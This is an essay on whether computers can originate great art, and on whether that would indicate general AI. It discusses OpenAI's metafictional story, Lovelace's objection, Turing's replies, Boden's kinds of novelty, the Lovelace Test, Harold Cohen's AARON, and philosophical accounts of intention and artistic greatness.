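# Can Computers Originate Great Art, and Would It Bear on General AI?

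## The two questions and how they could be connected

Computer-generated art is text, pictures, music or film in which a program settles most of the details. Programmers have made it since the 1950s, but the debate about it is older. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, in notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, denied that the machine could originate anything. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that no machine would equal the brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Lovelace's remark is about where the new things in a work come from, while Jefferson's is about what a work would reveal about its maker. Arguments about AI and art still mix these two issues. The first question is whether a computer can originate great art. The second is whether doing so would show progress toward general AI, a machine with something like the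 full range of human intellectual abilities.

### One story, two questions

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, posted a short story on X. A new OpenAI model had written it from a single instruction: "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." (Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making.) The Daily Dot (2025) counted 1,184 words. The narrator is a chatbot. A woman named Mila, who has lost a man named Kai, gives it his texts and emails so that it can answer her in his voice. She visits less and less often, then stops. Throughout the story, the narrator breaks off to admit that there is no Mila and no Kai, only an instruction to write about grief. Altman wrote that it was the first piece of AI writing to leave him "really struck".

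Many readers disliked the story. The Daily Dot reported that people online were tearing it apart, and a critic in The Spectator would rather have read the back of a toothpaste tube, but noted that the novelist Jeanette Winterson had taken the other side. Two scholars of narrative, Jim Phelan and Stefan Iversen, argued both sides on the podcast Project Narrative (2025). They praised the story's construction, with its three levels (Mila and Kai, the chatbot that tells their story, and whoever instructed the chatbot) and the way the chatbot is left with something like a loss of its own as Mila learns to live with hers. But they found that Mila and Kai never seem like real people, because the narrator keeps reminding the reader that they are invented. The story also ends three or four times, and some of its images are strained, such as a Thursday that "tastes of almost Friday".

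Whether the machine originated great art is two questions. *Great art* means work of the highest rank in its form, not just work that is competent, pleasing or able to pass as human, and even Altman did not claim that much. To *originate* is to be the source of what is new in a work, rather than the instrument for carrying out someone else's idea. It is unclear how far the chatbot did this. The phrase Iversen liked best, in which the chatbot calls itself "a democracy of ghosts", comes from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*. The narrator also claims to have orders to "be original", which Altman's instruction did not contain. Iversen took this as a trace of hidden instructions from OpenAI. That may be right, but the narrator makes things up throughout, and the order could be another invention. Altman did not say in the post whether he had picked this story out of several.

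Other cases make credit even harder to assign. The fall 2026 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, included "The Last Hours", an AI-generated story about the death of the mathematician Alan Turing. According to D'Ammassa's *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery* (2026), people gave one program an essay and an instruction, passed the result to a second program along with a passage of E. M. Forster, showed drafts to the journal's staff and contributors, and then prompted again. D'Ammassa, a hostile critic, concludes that the programs were tools in human hands. The issue's editors, Daniela Rus and Joanna Scott, wrote that "generation is not imagination".

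Some of the disagreement is over words. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different definitions of creativity can lead to contradictory conclusions about AI. For example, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that current AI agents are creative if judged by their output, though not at the most sophisticated levels, but still lack key parts of creativity if judged by the process behind that output and by the personal and social side of creativity. In *Can Computers Create Art?*, the computer scientist Hertzmann (2018) separates technical questions from questions about authorship. Someone who understands the technology can settle whether a program is capable of a given result, much as one can settle whether a car reaches 100 miles per hour, but whether people would ever widely credit software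 as the author of an artwork is a matter of psychology and philosophy.

Suppose critics had ranked the Mila story with Chekhov's and agreed that the model was the source of what was new in it. Would the model then be a general AI, nearly one, or just a very good writer of stories?

### General, narrow and generative

In this report, *general AI*, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a single AI system that has roughly the breadth of human intellectual abilities and can learn tasks beyond those it was built for. Published definitions vary in how demanding they are. A *narrow system* does one kind of task, however well, and cannot transfer that ability to other kinds. The philosopher Moruzzi (2020), in *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games but cannot follow the nuances of a dialogue in a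 novel.

A *generative model* is a program that learns from many examples (texts, images, recordings) and produces new items of the same kind. A large language model is a generative model for text. A generative model can be narrow, such as one that produces only portraits of imaginary people. The leading language models are much broader. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) used a single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, to produce a sophisticated social science paper, several playable games and a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word begins with *s*.

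A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold a compressed record of how people write, from spelling and grammar to the shapes of plots. Developers then usually train the model further on ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to produce text that the raters prefer.

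To write a story, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the instruction and the text so far, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. The same instruction will therefore usually give a different story each time. Newer models also write long working notes before they answer, but they produce those notes in the same way. The chatbot in Altman's story expects to "flatten back into probability distributions" once the reader leaves, which Iversen thought fairly close to a technical description. The model does not retrieve a finished story from storage, but it can reproduce a memorable phrase whole, which is probably how Nabokov's words got in.

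Most image generators use a different procedure called diffusion. Developers add varying amounts of random speckle to captioned pictures and train a network to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure speckle and removes the estimated speckle a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description. Some newer generators instead build an image piece by piece, the way a language model writes text.

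### Four possible links

A person who thinks that great art by a machine would matter for general AI may have any of four claims in mind.

- The *necessity claim*: only a general intelligence could originate great art. If a program wrote a novel that belonged beside *Middlemarch*, it would have to be an AGI, because nothing less could have written it.
- The *sufficiency claim*: any general intelligence would be able to originate great art. An AGI that its makers built to run a hospital could turn to composing and in time write a great string quartet.
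- The *evidence claim*: a machine's originating great art would make it more likely that the machine is, or is close to, general AI. Someone who heard such a quartet, and knew nothing else about the program behind it, ought to raise their estimate of what else the program can do.
- The *contribution claim*: research on making machines artistic helps to bring about general AI. Engineers who work out how to keep a plot consistent for four hundred pages might find that the same method lets a system carry through long projects of other kinds.

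The necessity and sufficiency claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. Great art could require general intelligence and still be beyond most general intelligences, as it is beyond most people. The necessity claim would then be true and the sufficiency claim false, and an AGI could do excellent science but paint dull pictures. Great art could instead be like arithmetic, which anyone with general intelligence can learn but a pocket calculator can also do. In that case, the sufficiency claim would be true and the necessity claim false.

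The contribution claim is about research and is independent of the other three. Chip makers developed graphics processors largely for video games, and researchers later trained neural networks on them, yet nobody considers drawing a video game a sign of general intelligence. Great art might also require an AGI even if research on art does nothing to create one, since the AGI could come from other work and produce great art afterwards.

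The evidence claim needs some arithmetic. Write $G$ for "this machine is a general AI" and $A$ for "this machine has originated great art". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, then gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(\text{not } G \mid A)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The left side is the odds that the machine is an AGI once the art is known, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The art affects the estimate only through the last fraction, which compares how often an AGI would originate great art with how often a lesser machine would. Great art is evidence of general AI whenever that fraction is above 1. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a machine is an AGI, that half of all AGIs would originate great art, and that 5% of lesser machines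 would. The fraction is 10, and the art raises the 20% to about 71%. The art is strong evidence here even though great art does not require general intelligence and general intelligence does not guarantee great art. If lesser machines improved until 40% of them could originate great art, the fraction would drop to 1.25, and the same art would raise the estimate only from 20% to about 24%.

The evidence claim therefore implies neither the necessity claim nor the sufficiency claim, but both bear on it. If the necessity claim is true, no machine short of AGI could originate great art, so a machine that did would have to be an AGI. Anyone who accepts the necessity claim must therefore accept the evidence claim too, unless they were already certain whether the machine was an AGI. If the sufficiency claim is true, great art is at least slight evidence of AGI, unless every lesser machine could originate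 it too. The sufficiency claim matters more when a machine cannot originate great art, because that machine is then not an AGI.

Under the formula, the weight of the evidence also depends on what one already knows. If nothing else is known about a program, a masterpiece from it could shift opinion a good deal. If the program has already written research papers and built games, people can judge its breadth from those, and the masterpiece may add little.

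Even people who write about this subject can easily slip between these claims. Moruzzi asks whether creativity is necessary for intelligence and whether intelligence implies creativity. The paper draws on a 2019 survey at the University of Nottingham, with 203 online respondents and two focus groups of ten. Respondents thought that AI lacked flexibility, knowledge of context and the ability to judge its own work, all of which researchers also want for AGI. They also thought it lacked feeling, personality and lived experience. Moruzzi infers from the first group of answers that a creative AI would need many of the features of an AGI, which is close to the necessity claim, though for creativity in general and not for great art. Moruzzi infers more tentatively from the second group that those features would not be enough, which denies the sufficiency claim. The paper closes with the contribution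 claim, that research on computational creativity may substantially advance AGI.

About two thirds of the online respondents had an academic background, and Moruzzi presents the survey as preliminary. A survey can establish what people think creativity requires, which may differ from what it does require. Moruzzi also writes that creativity is a necessary element of intelligence and that intelligence is not sufficient for creativity. Read strictly, these statements conflict, because if nothing counts as intelligent without creativity, then whatever is intelligent is creative. They are consistent only if "creativity" means an ability in the first statement, such as solving new kinds of problem, and a title that people are willing to grant in the second. Moruzzi's second hypothesis does at one point concern whether people would *accept* that an AI is creative, rather than whether it is.

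### Why the answer matters

The four claims imply different interpretations of a great novel written by a machine. If the necessity claim is true, the novel would show that general AI had arrived. If only the evidence claim is true, the novel is one sign among others, and a weaker one as narrower programs get better at writing novels. People's views on these claims also shape what they expect a machine mind to be like. Those who think general intelligence brings artistic ability with it will expect such a mind to make art that could move them. Others can imagine one that runs a laboratory superbly but never makes good art.

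The dispute over what people value in art has already reached publishers and prize juries. Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction, much of it fan fiction and erotica. In May 2026 a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations that AI had generated the winning story, and the magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners since 2012, ended the arrangement. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that AI-detection software is unreliable and biased against speakers of non-standard English. In October three French entrepreneurs announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for fiction co-written with AI, declaring, "Only the work itself matters" (The Straits Times, *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’*, 2026). Dancey-Downs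 (2026), in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, thinks the prize sends the wrong message.

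## What it takes for a computer to originate a work

Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the last of her notes on the design, she wrote that it "has no pretensions to *originate* anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have since turned these remarks into a general objection to machine creativity. Several of the criteria for judging a program like the one behind Altman's story come from attempts to answer that objection or make it precise.

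### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as one of nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He noticed that Lovelace did not write "only", so her remark is milder than the popular slogan that a computer can do *only* what we tell it to do. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had pointed out in 1949 that the remark does not rule out a future machine that learns. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could have imitated any later digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, Babbage's could have too, though Lovelace had no evidence of it.

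The objection comes in three versions, and Turing replied to each separately. In one version, a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. His reply shows that having learned from others can't be what disqualifies machines, since it would disqualify people too, but it doesn't show that machines originate anything. It is still a good answer to the complaint that a language model merely rearranges what people have written. It leaves open how much a particular model adds to what it learned, and some people clearly add much more than others.

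Another version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he worked out what to expect from them hastily and got it wrong. He thought people underrate this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a "creative mental act" whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine. That seems true, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves credit, since readers surprised by a book credit its author.

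Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), called this reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. They argue that computers surprise us because we are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware fails, and that none of this is origination. The encyclopedia entry defends Turing by arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation, since they keep producing new sentences that suit the occasion. Language models now do this routinely. If that is all origination takes, computers can originate, but a remark about the weather would then count as origination as much as a sonnet would.

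The third version is the slogan itself, and Turing's reply to it has held up best. He proposed writing a simple program, like a child's mind, and then teaching it. The machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward. Developers who train language models on people's ratings do something similar. Turing expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignatorant" of what was going on inside the machine, whereas someone using a computer for ordinary calculation wants a clear picture of every step. So nobody orders each thing a learning machine does. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him. But a machine may do something nobody ordered by copying an example, and then anything new in the result did not come from the machine.

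### New to whom, and new in what way

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is *psychologically* new if it is new to whoever had it, even if others had it before. It is *historically* new if nobody had ever had it before. A student who independently works out a known theorem has a psychologically new idea. Boden thinks psychological novelty is the kind to explain, because historically new ideas are just psychologically new ideas that nobody else had before.

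She also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. *Combination* joins familiar ideas that people do not usually connect. Shakespeare joins sleep to mending when Macbeth speaks of sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care", and the image works because readers know what a worn sleeve and a worried mind have in common. *Exploration* takes an established style, such as a school of painting or a type of chemical theory, and finds out what its rules allow, as David Cope's program did when it composed new "Chopin" mazurkas. *Transformation* changes one of the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened a new branch of chemistry.

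Transformation is the most prestigious kind of creativity, but a computer should not have to achieve it to count as originating a work, because most human artists would fail that test. Boden observes that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring. She also notes that the boundary between exploration and transformation is blurred, since any small rule change allows something that was impossible before.

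A program can change its own rules if those rules include instructions for doing so. In evolutionary art, a program makes random changes to the small programs that draw its images, someone picks the best results, and the program varies those in turn. Karl Sims's 1991 system showed twelve images at a time, and a person chose one or two to breed from. The changes could nest one image-drawing program inside another, so the offspring often looked nothing like their parents. Boden judged the system almost too transformational, because it could never settle into a style. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as a different value for one number. His images kept a recognisable style, and he admitted that he could not have imagined them himself.

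Boden therefore corrects the slogan to say that a computer can do only what its program *enables* it to do, which is far more than anyone has explicitly told it to do. Another of her judgements is now out of date. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because a program could join ideas endlessly but lacked the knowledge of the world to tell which combinations were apt. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from text, and they easily produce apt metaphors, along with many bad ones.

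Her two kinds of novelty are harder to apply to language models. A person may unknowingly repeat a line from a forgotten poem, and a language model always runs a similar risk because it has processed more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. A phrase from its training text is hard to call new to the model, even if the user has never seen it. Outsiders usually can't check whether a phrase was in that text, because most developers of leading models don't publish their training data.

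### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted something stricter than Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. They thought that it rewards trickery. Their alternative, the Lovelace Test, concerns the relation between a machine, its output and the person who designed it. An artificial agent $A$, designed by a human $H$, passes if and only if all three of these conditions hold:

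1. $A$ produces an output $o$.
2. $A$'s producing $o$ is not a fluke hardware error. It results from processes that $A$ can repeat.
3. $H$ cannot explain, by appeal to $A$'s architecture, knowledge-base and core functions, how $A$ produced $o$, and neither can anyone who has $H$'s knowledge and resources.

None of the conditions requires $o$ to be good, or even new. The third condition matters most, and it depends on $H$ as much as on $A$. Suppose that two people write the same program, and it prints the same poem for both. One understands the program thoroughly and can trace each line of the poem to a rule. The other put it together by trial and error and cannot explain how it produced the poem. If the test measures what each designer can explain at the time, the second designer's machine originated the poem and the first designer's did not, although the machines did exactly the same thing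 and only the designers' understanding differed.

If the designer has unlimited time to study the code, it is hard to see how any machine could pass the original Lovelace test. Anyone able to build a machine could, with enough time, explain what it did, and if the machine learns, they could work out which data led to the output. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports this criticism and proposes an easier successor.

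The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly objects that the test does not specify how detailed an explanation has to be. Nobody can account for every detail of what a long program prints, so if the explanation must be complete, ordinary software passes. If a rough sketch is enough (the machine took some input, processed it and produced an answer), then nothing passes, including people, since the same sketch fits them. It is also doubtful that a work must resist explanation to count as originated, because even if neuroscientists could one day explain exactly how Emily Brontë's brain produced *Wuthering Heights*, she would still have originated it.

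Whether developers can explain a neural network's output depends on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a language model know its architecture and weights, and can rerun the calculation that led to any given word. But that calculation is billions of multiplications, which don't show why the model produced one image for grief rather than another. When a network mistakes a photograph of a cat for a toaster, the mistake is often just as hard to explain, so an output isn't original merely because it is hard to explain.

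Bringsjord answered this in an interview in *Thinking Machines?* (2020), published by Mind Matters, a site that argues for human exceptionalism. He accepted that networks are black boxes, and that defenders of AI could therefore say they meet one of his conditions. But he said that a network that keeps a car in its lane is learning a simple function that people already understand. He said the same of AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go with moves that astonished experts, because a method for playing Go perfectly exists in principle, even if no one could carry it out. He considers a novel different because nobody has an algorithm for writing one. He would take notice if a machine wrote a novel "of the right sort" and background checks showed that it held no stored novel or passages.

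This prevents lane-keeping from passing the test, but only by adding a requirement, not among the three conditions, that the task be one people do not already know how to reduce to rules. Fiction meets that requirement, because nobody has written down a rule that turns an instruction into a good story, yet language models write stories. Whether they pass would still depend on whether they copied and whether the result is "of the right sort", and neither has much to do with what the designer can explain. It seems better to ask directly whether the designer, or anyone else, supplied what is new in the work.

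### Cohen and AARON

AARON, a drawing program, is a good case for asking what it takes for a computer to originate a work, because one person, Harold Cohen, wrote its rules and kept thinking about the results for decades. Cohen was a successful British painter who had exhibited at the Venice Biennale and Documenta before he moved to California in 1968, as The Yale Review recounts. He then spent two years at Stanford's AI laboratory and developed AARON. At the Tate Gallery in 1983, it made drawings with a robotic arm, which Cohen coloured by hand and visitors took away. Later versions did the colouring too, according to the Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?*. Discover's *Artificial Genius* concluded that who had created AARON's paintings was "by no means clear".

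AARON made its choices within rules that Cohen wrote for building up figures and arranging them. It was not a neural network and did not learn from other people's pictures. So the style was Cohen's, but he can't have had the idea for each picture. *The Art of Self-Assembly* (Cohen, 2009) describes a version that a science centre in Pittsburgh planned to run continuously for ten years. It kept adding shapes in the foreground and deleting the oldest ones from the background, so a substantially new image appeared about every five minutes. Ten years at that rate would produce roughly a million images, nearly all of which Cohen would never see.

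AARON most plausibly went beyond its author, Cohen, in its use of colour. Boden reports that Cohen called himself a "first-class colorist" and AARON a "world-class" one, and admitted that it produced colour schemes he would not have had the courage to use. This is also a good objection to the Lovelace Test. AARON would fail the test, because Cohen wrote the colouring rules and could presumably have used them to explain any given scheme, yet he had not thought of those schemes himself.

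But *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (Sundararajan, 2014) reports that Cohen consistently rejected the claim that the machine was creative. He also refused to assign the credit to either the programmer or the program alone. In a 1976 essay quoted by Right Click Save, he wrote that most searching questions about machines "turn out to be questions about the nature of people". Before anyone could decide whether AARON was creative, they would have to decide what they meant by creative behaviour. At first he wanted AARON to make pictures that could pass for human work, but by 1995, according to The Yale Review, he was happier when one looked like the work of "somebody who is seeing the world for the first time".

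Boden's distinctions offer one way to explain how AARON could be a better colourist than Cohen and still not be creative. AARON explored a space that Cohen had laid out, sometimes better than he could, but the space itself changed only when Cohen rewrote the program. This may not have been Cohen's own reason for denying that AARON was creative. If it was, he held AARON to a standard that many human painters would not meet, since they too work all their lives in a style that someone else invented.

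### Who originates a prompted work

A prompted story or image involves more people than AARON's pictures did. Developers build and train the model, thousands or millions of authors and artists supply the examples, and someone types the prompt. One way to divide the credit is to ask how the work would change if each contributor were different.

It often makes no difference who types a prompt, as long as the words are the same. Altman's eleven words set the genre, theme and metafictional form of the Mila story, and they would have done so for anybody. Prompters who do more, like the people behind the *Dædalus* story, have a larger claim to the work. With images, a simple experiment separates the prompter's part from the rest. If the same description with different starting speckle gives twenty different pictures, the differences among them did not come from the description.

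With different developers, the story would have a different tone and different habits, since training on ratings shapes both. But developers rarely have a particular story in mind. Readers would not notice if almost any one writer were missing from the training texts, though the model could not write at all without any of them. Occasionally a single writer does matter. The phrase "democracy of ghosts" comes from Nabokov, so neither the model nor anyone at OpenAI deserves credit for it.

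Some theorists conclude that all the credit is shared among the people involved. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) disagree in *Creativity Reconsidered*, arguing that none of these people could accurately foresee what the system would produce, so none of them intended it. The prompter's part is usually small, and some systems reduce it further by having a language model rewrite the prompt before the image generator receives it. They allow that the case may be different when the same person trains a small model and prompts it.

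Their argument works against the claim that programmers or prompters *intended* the particular result, but it doesn't establish that the model originated it. In Mozart's dice music, which Boden mentions in another context, throws of a die decide the order of short passages that Mozart had already composed. Nobody credits the die for the resulting piece, even though nobody could foresee it. To credit a model, one has to show that the unforeseen part came from something it learned to do and not from the random draw of tokens. This can usually be shown, because random draws alone would give gibberish, and the probabilities that the network computes make the story coherent. But the network learned those probabilities from the authors it was trained on, so Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching applies again.

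### Does the maker have to mean it?

Many philosophers think that creating a thing also requires trying to create it. Pearson and colleagues call this the Intentional Agency Condition, which requires a creative agent to act on goals that it consciously represents and desires. The philosopher Berys Gaut supports the condition with the example of someone who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful and original picture. That person was not creative, because the picture came about by luck. Gaut also thinks a tree is not creative when it grows an elegant canopy, since it has no beliefs or desires and so is not acting at all. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that to call people creative is to praise them, and that praise makes sense only for those who are responsible for what they did.

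Pearson and colleagues want to drop the condition, partly because of how people now talk. They found that the phrase "creative AI" had recently become much more common in Google's collection of books, where its use rose sharply from about 2017, and in a 23.5-billion-word collection of online news. They concede that some of the writers may have used it to deny that AI is creative. A bigger problem with this part of their argument, I think, is that "creative AI" is often the name of a type of product, as "creative software" is, and people can use it without praising the program.

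Their better evidence is that several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions, so those philosophers can't be mistaking it for a person.

Their other argument is that human artists often fail the condition too, because they start without a clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they did it. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares such artists to a guitar. Strumming a guitar tuned to an open chord produces harmony that is no accident, though the guitar did not intend it. Training tunes a network in a similar way, and experience tunes a songwriter. Pearson and colleagues think this is nearly right, but that a single success could be a fluke, or the first of many near-copies. They propose that creativity is an ability. A creative system is organised so that it has produced at least one new and valuable thing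 and could do so again, in a way that is directed at a goal and not merely random. Intentions are then good evidence of creativity but not necessary for it, and repeated success and adapting to obstacles are also evidence. Gaut's clumsy visitor does not count as creative because the visitor could not do it again. Brontë does, even with only one novel, because her planning and the many smaller inventions in the book indicate that she could have written others.

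The opponents Pearson and colleagues name all wrote before this proposal, but a defender of the condition has a strong reply to it. A kaleidoscope produces new and attractive patterns for as long as someone turns it. Its maker designed it to do so, and the patterns are neither fixed in advance nor wholly random. It has much of what Pearson and colleagues count as evidence of creative ability, yet hardly anyone would call it creative. They can exclude it by requiring that the system be directed at a goal, but that puts agency back in the definition, and they then have to say what sort of goal is enough. They count the end point of a program as a goal, but a washing machine's program has an end point too. The defender will say that the goals that set a painter apart are the ones the painter understands and cares about, which is nearly the condition they set out to remove.

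Unlike a kaleidoscope, a language model can revise its story when it learns that the story is dull, and this difference does not depend on consciousness. So the comparison with a kaleidoscope shows that creativity needs more than a reliable supply of novelties, but not that it needs conscious goals. The argument from praise is harder to dismiss. Pearson and colleagues suggest that calling a program creative expresses approval without implying that it deserves any credit, and someone who cares about credit will think that this concedes the main point. That concession matters less for origination, which is about where the new thing came from.

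### The Mila story, criterion by criterion

If Lovelace's objection is that computers do only what people order, the Mila story is a counterexample, because nobody ordered Mila, Kai or the visits that become rarer and stop. If the objection is that computers produce nothing really new, the phrase borrowed from *Pnin* counts against the story. The rest may have come from the computer's training, as a human writer's work may come from reading. Readers' surprise does little to settle the question, since the same story struck Altman and bored the critic in *The Spectator*.

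By Boden's criteria, the text as a whole is almost certainly new in history, but that is a low bar because most emails are too. Whether its better ideas were new to the model depends on training data that OpenAI has not published. The text explores metafiction without changing its rules. A narrator who admits to being invented is a familiar device, though a chatbot suits the role. Boden also requires value, and readers disagreed about whether the text had it.

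The story meets the first two conditions of the Lovelace Test, since the model produced it by a process that it can repeat, even if the next run would give a different story. The third condition depends on what counts as an explanation. If rerunning the calculation is enough, the model fails, because OpenAI could in principle do that. If OpenAI has to explain why the story took this form and not another, the model probably passes. The background check that Bringsjord wants would find at least one source for the story, Nabokov.

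Under the Intentional Agency Condition, the model originated the story only if it had conscious goals. The narrator's talk of loss isn't evidence that it did, because the narrator is a character. If the model had no conscious goals, nobody meant to write this particular story, since Altman had only asked for a story and Nabokov was writing about something else.

On the view that creativity is an ability, one story isn't enough to show that the model is creative. We would also need to see what else it wrote, for this instruction and for others. If its other stories were as good and differed from one another, the ability was the model's. If Altman picked the best of a hundred similar stories, much of the credit belongs to his choice.

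## What makes a work great, and whether a machine's work could qualify

Even a model that reliably originated stories might never write a great one. Arguments about machine-made art often establish only an easier claim, such as that a work could pass for a person's or that many people enjoyed it.

### Passing, pleasing and being great

A work passes as human when people can't tell that a machine made it. It can pass without being great, because most of what people make isn't great either. A machine's clumsy limerick can pass, for example, because most limericks are clumsy. A great work could also fail to pass if it were unlike anything a person would make. Long before language models, The Yale Review's *Creativity, Poetic Language and Computer* held that readers could not readily pick out a computer's poetic images as less vivid or original than a poet's. More recently, Cao's *What Makes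 Creation Human?* (2026) cites experiments in which listeners could not always tell AI-generated music from human compositions.

Whether people like a work depends on mood, age and fashion. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume observed that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he thought it pointless to dispute such preferences. But he also thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was wrong. In *The Affective Fallacy*, the literary critic Wimsatt and the philosopher Beardsley gave that name to the mistake of judging a poem by its psychological effects, which they described as a confusion between the poem and its results.

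Greatness is a matter of rank, so judging it means comparing a work with the best in its form. The philosopher Anthony Savile wrote in *The Test of Time* (1982) that great art takes us "to the limits of what we believe possible", according to the London Review of Books' *The Critical Historians of Art*. Philosophers disagree about what makes a work great, and three odd cases illustrate the disagreement.

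### A forgery, a second *Quixote* and a poem typed by chance

The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren resented the critics who had dismissed his work. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, he planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it, and then reveal that he had painted it. He collected old canvases, crushed his own lapis lazuli, used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would give him away, and worked out how to make the paint crack convincingly. When a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* in 1937, the eminent scholar Abraham Bredius declared it Vermeer's masterpiece and "every inch a Vermeer". The forgery was so profitable that van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more. He confessed only after the war, on trial for selling a Dutch national treasure to the enemy, because one of his forgeries had ended up in Hermann Göring's collection.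 His forgeries had flaws, and some later ones are plainly bad, but the philosophical case supposes a perfect forgery that nobody could tell from a great Vermeer by looking.

Jorge Luis Borges invented the second case in his story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939). Menard, a French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write *Don Quixote* again, arriving at the same words by his own efforts rather than copying them. He finishes two chapters and part of a third before he dies. The narrator, a solemn admirer, compares a sentence about truth and history in the two versions. The words are identical, but he finds only a rhetorical flourish in Cervantes's sentence and a startling philosophical idea in Menard's. Borges was making fun of critics, but philosophers have taken the puzzle seriously.

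In the last case, a monkey hits typewriter keys at random and produces a fine sonnet that nobody has written before. This will never happen, but the case separates the quality of a poem from any skill in making it.

### The experience a work can give

Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argued that critics should judge a poem without asking what the poet meant to do. A successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, so critics have to look outside the poem only for an intention that never took effect in it. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine: "One demands that it work." They also thought readers should attribute a poem's feelings to its speaker, so it would not matter whether the author had felt them.

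Critics may still use dictionaries and whatever else the public knows about a language and its literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, Beardsley later defined a work of art, in part, as something its maker intended to be capable of giving an experience with a marked aesthetic character. Taken as an account of greatness, this definition emphasizes what a work can give an attentive reader, so a great poem remains great even when its reader is tired.

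On this account, the perfect forgery is as good as the Vermeer it resembles, Menard's chapters are exactly as good as Cervantes's, and the monkey's sonnet is as good as it would have been if a poet had written it. Arthur Koestler accepted the conclusion about forgery, and thought that people who would buy an original but not a reproduction they couldn't tell from it were confused or snobbish. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin went further about Menard. They held that the same words in the same order are the same text, so he only produced the *Quixote* again. *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art* contrasts their view with that of the critic Hugh Kenner.

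Beardsley argued that a text can mean something no author intended, which would answer the objection that the sonnet means nothing because nobody meant anything by it. His example was a printer's error that turned "righteous indignation" into "righteous indigestion", which readers understand perfectly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the natural reply that such accidents make sense only because they resemble texts that people did intend. Even if that is right, it is a weak objection to a language model's stories having meaning, because the model learned from a huge number of sentences that people did intend. *Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of literary meaning and finds that only two show any promise for AI-generated works. One finds the meaning in public conventions of language, and the other in what an imagined author would have meant.

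Beardsley's definition of art mentions intention, but it also covers objects such as vases that workers turn out mechanically, because they belong to a kind that people usually make for aesthetic purposes. A machine's sonnet would be art for the same reason. It could therefore be great, and good readers could know that from a careful enough reading.

### The achievement behind the work

Dutton thought Koestler had left out much of what people appreciate in art. He imagined a listener who is dazzled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* and then learns that the pianist played slowly and engineers sped up the recording. The sound has not changed, but the listener loses enthusiasm. Dutton thought this was reasonable, because part of what the listener had admired was the pianist's apparent skill.

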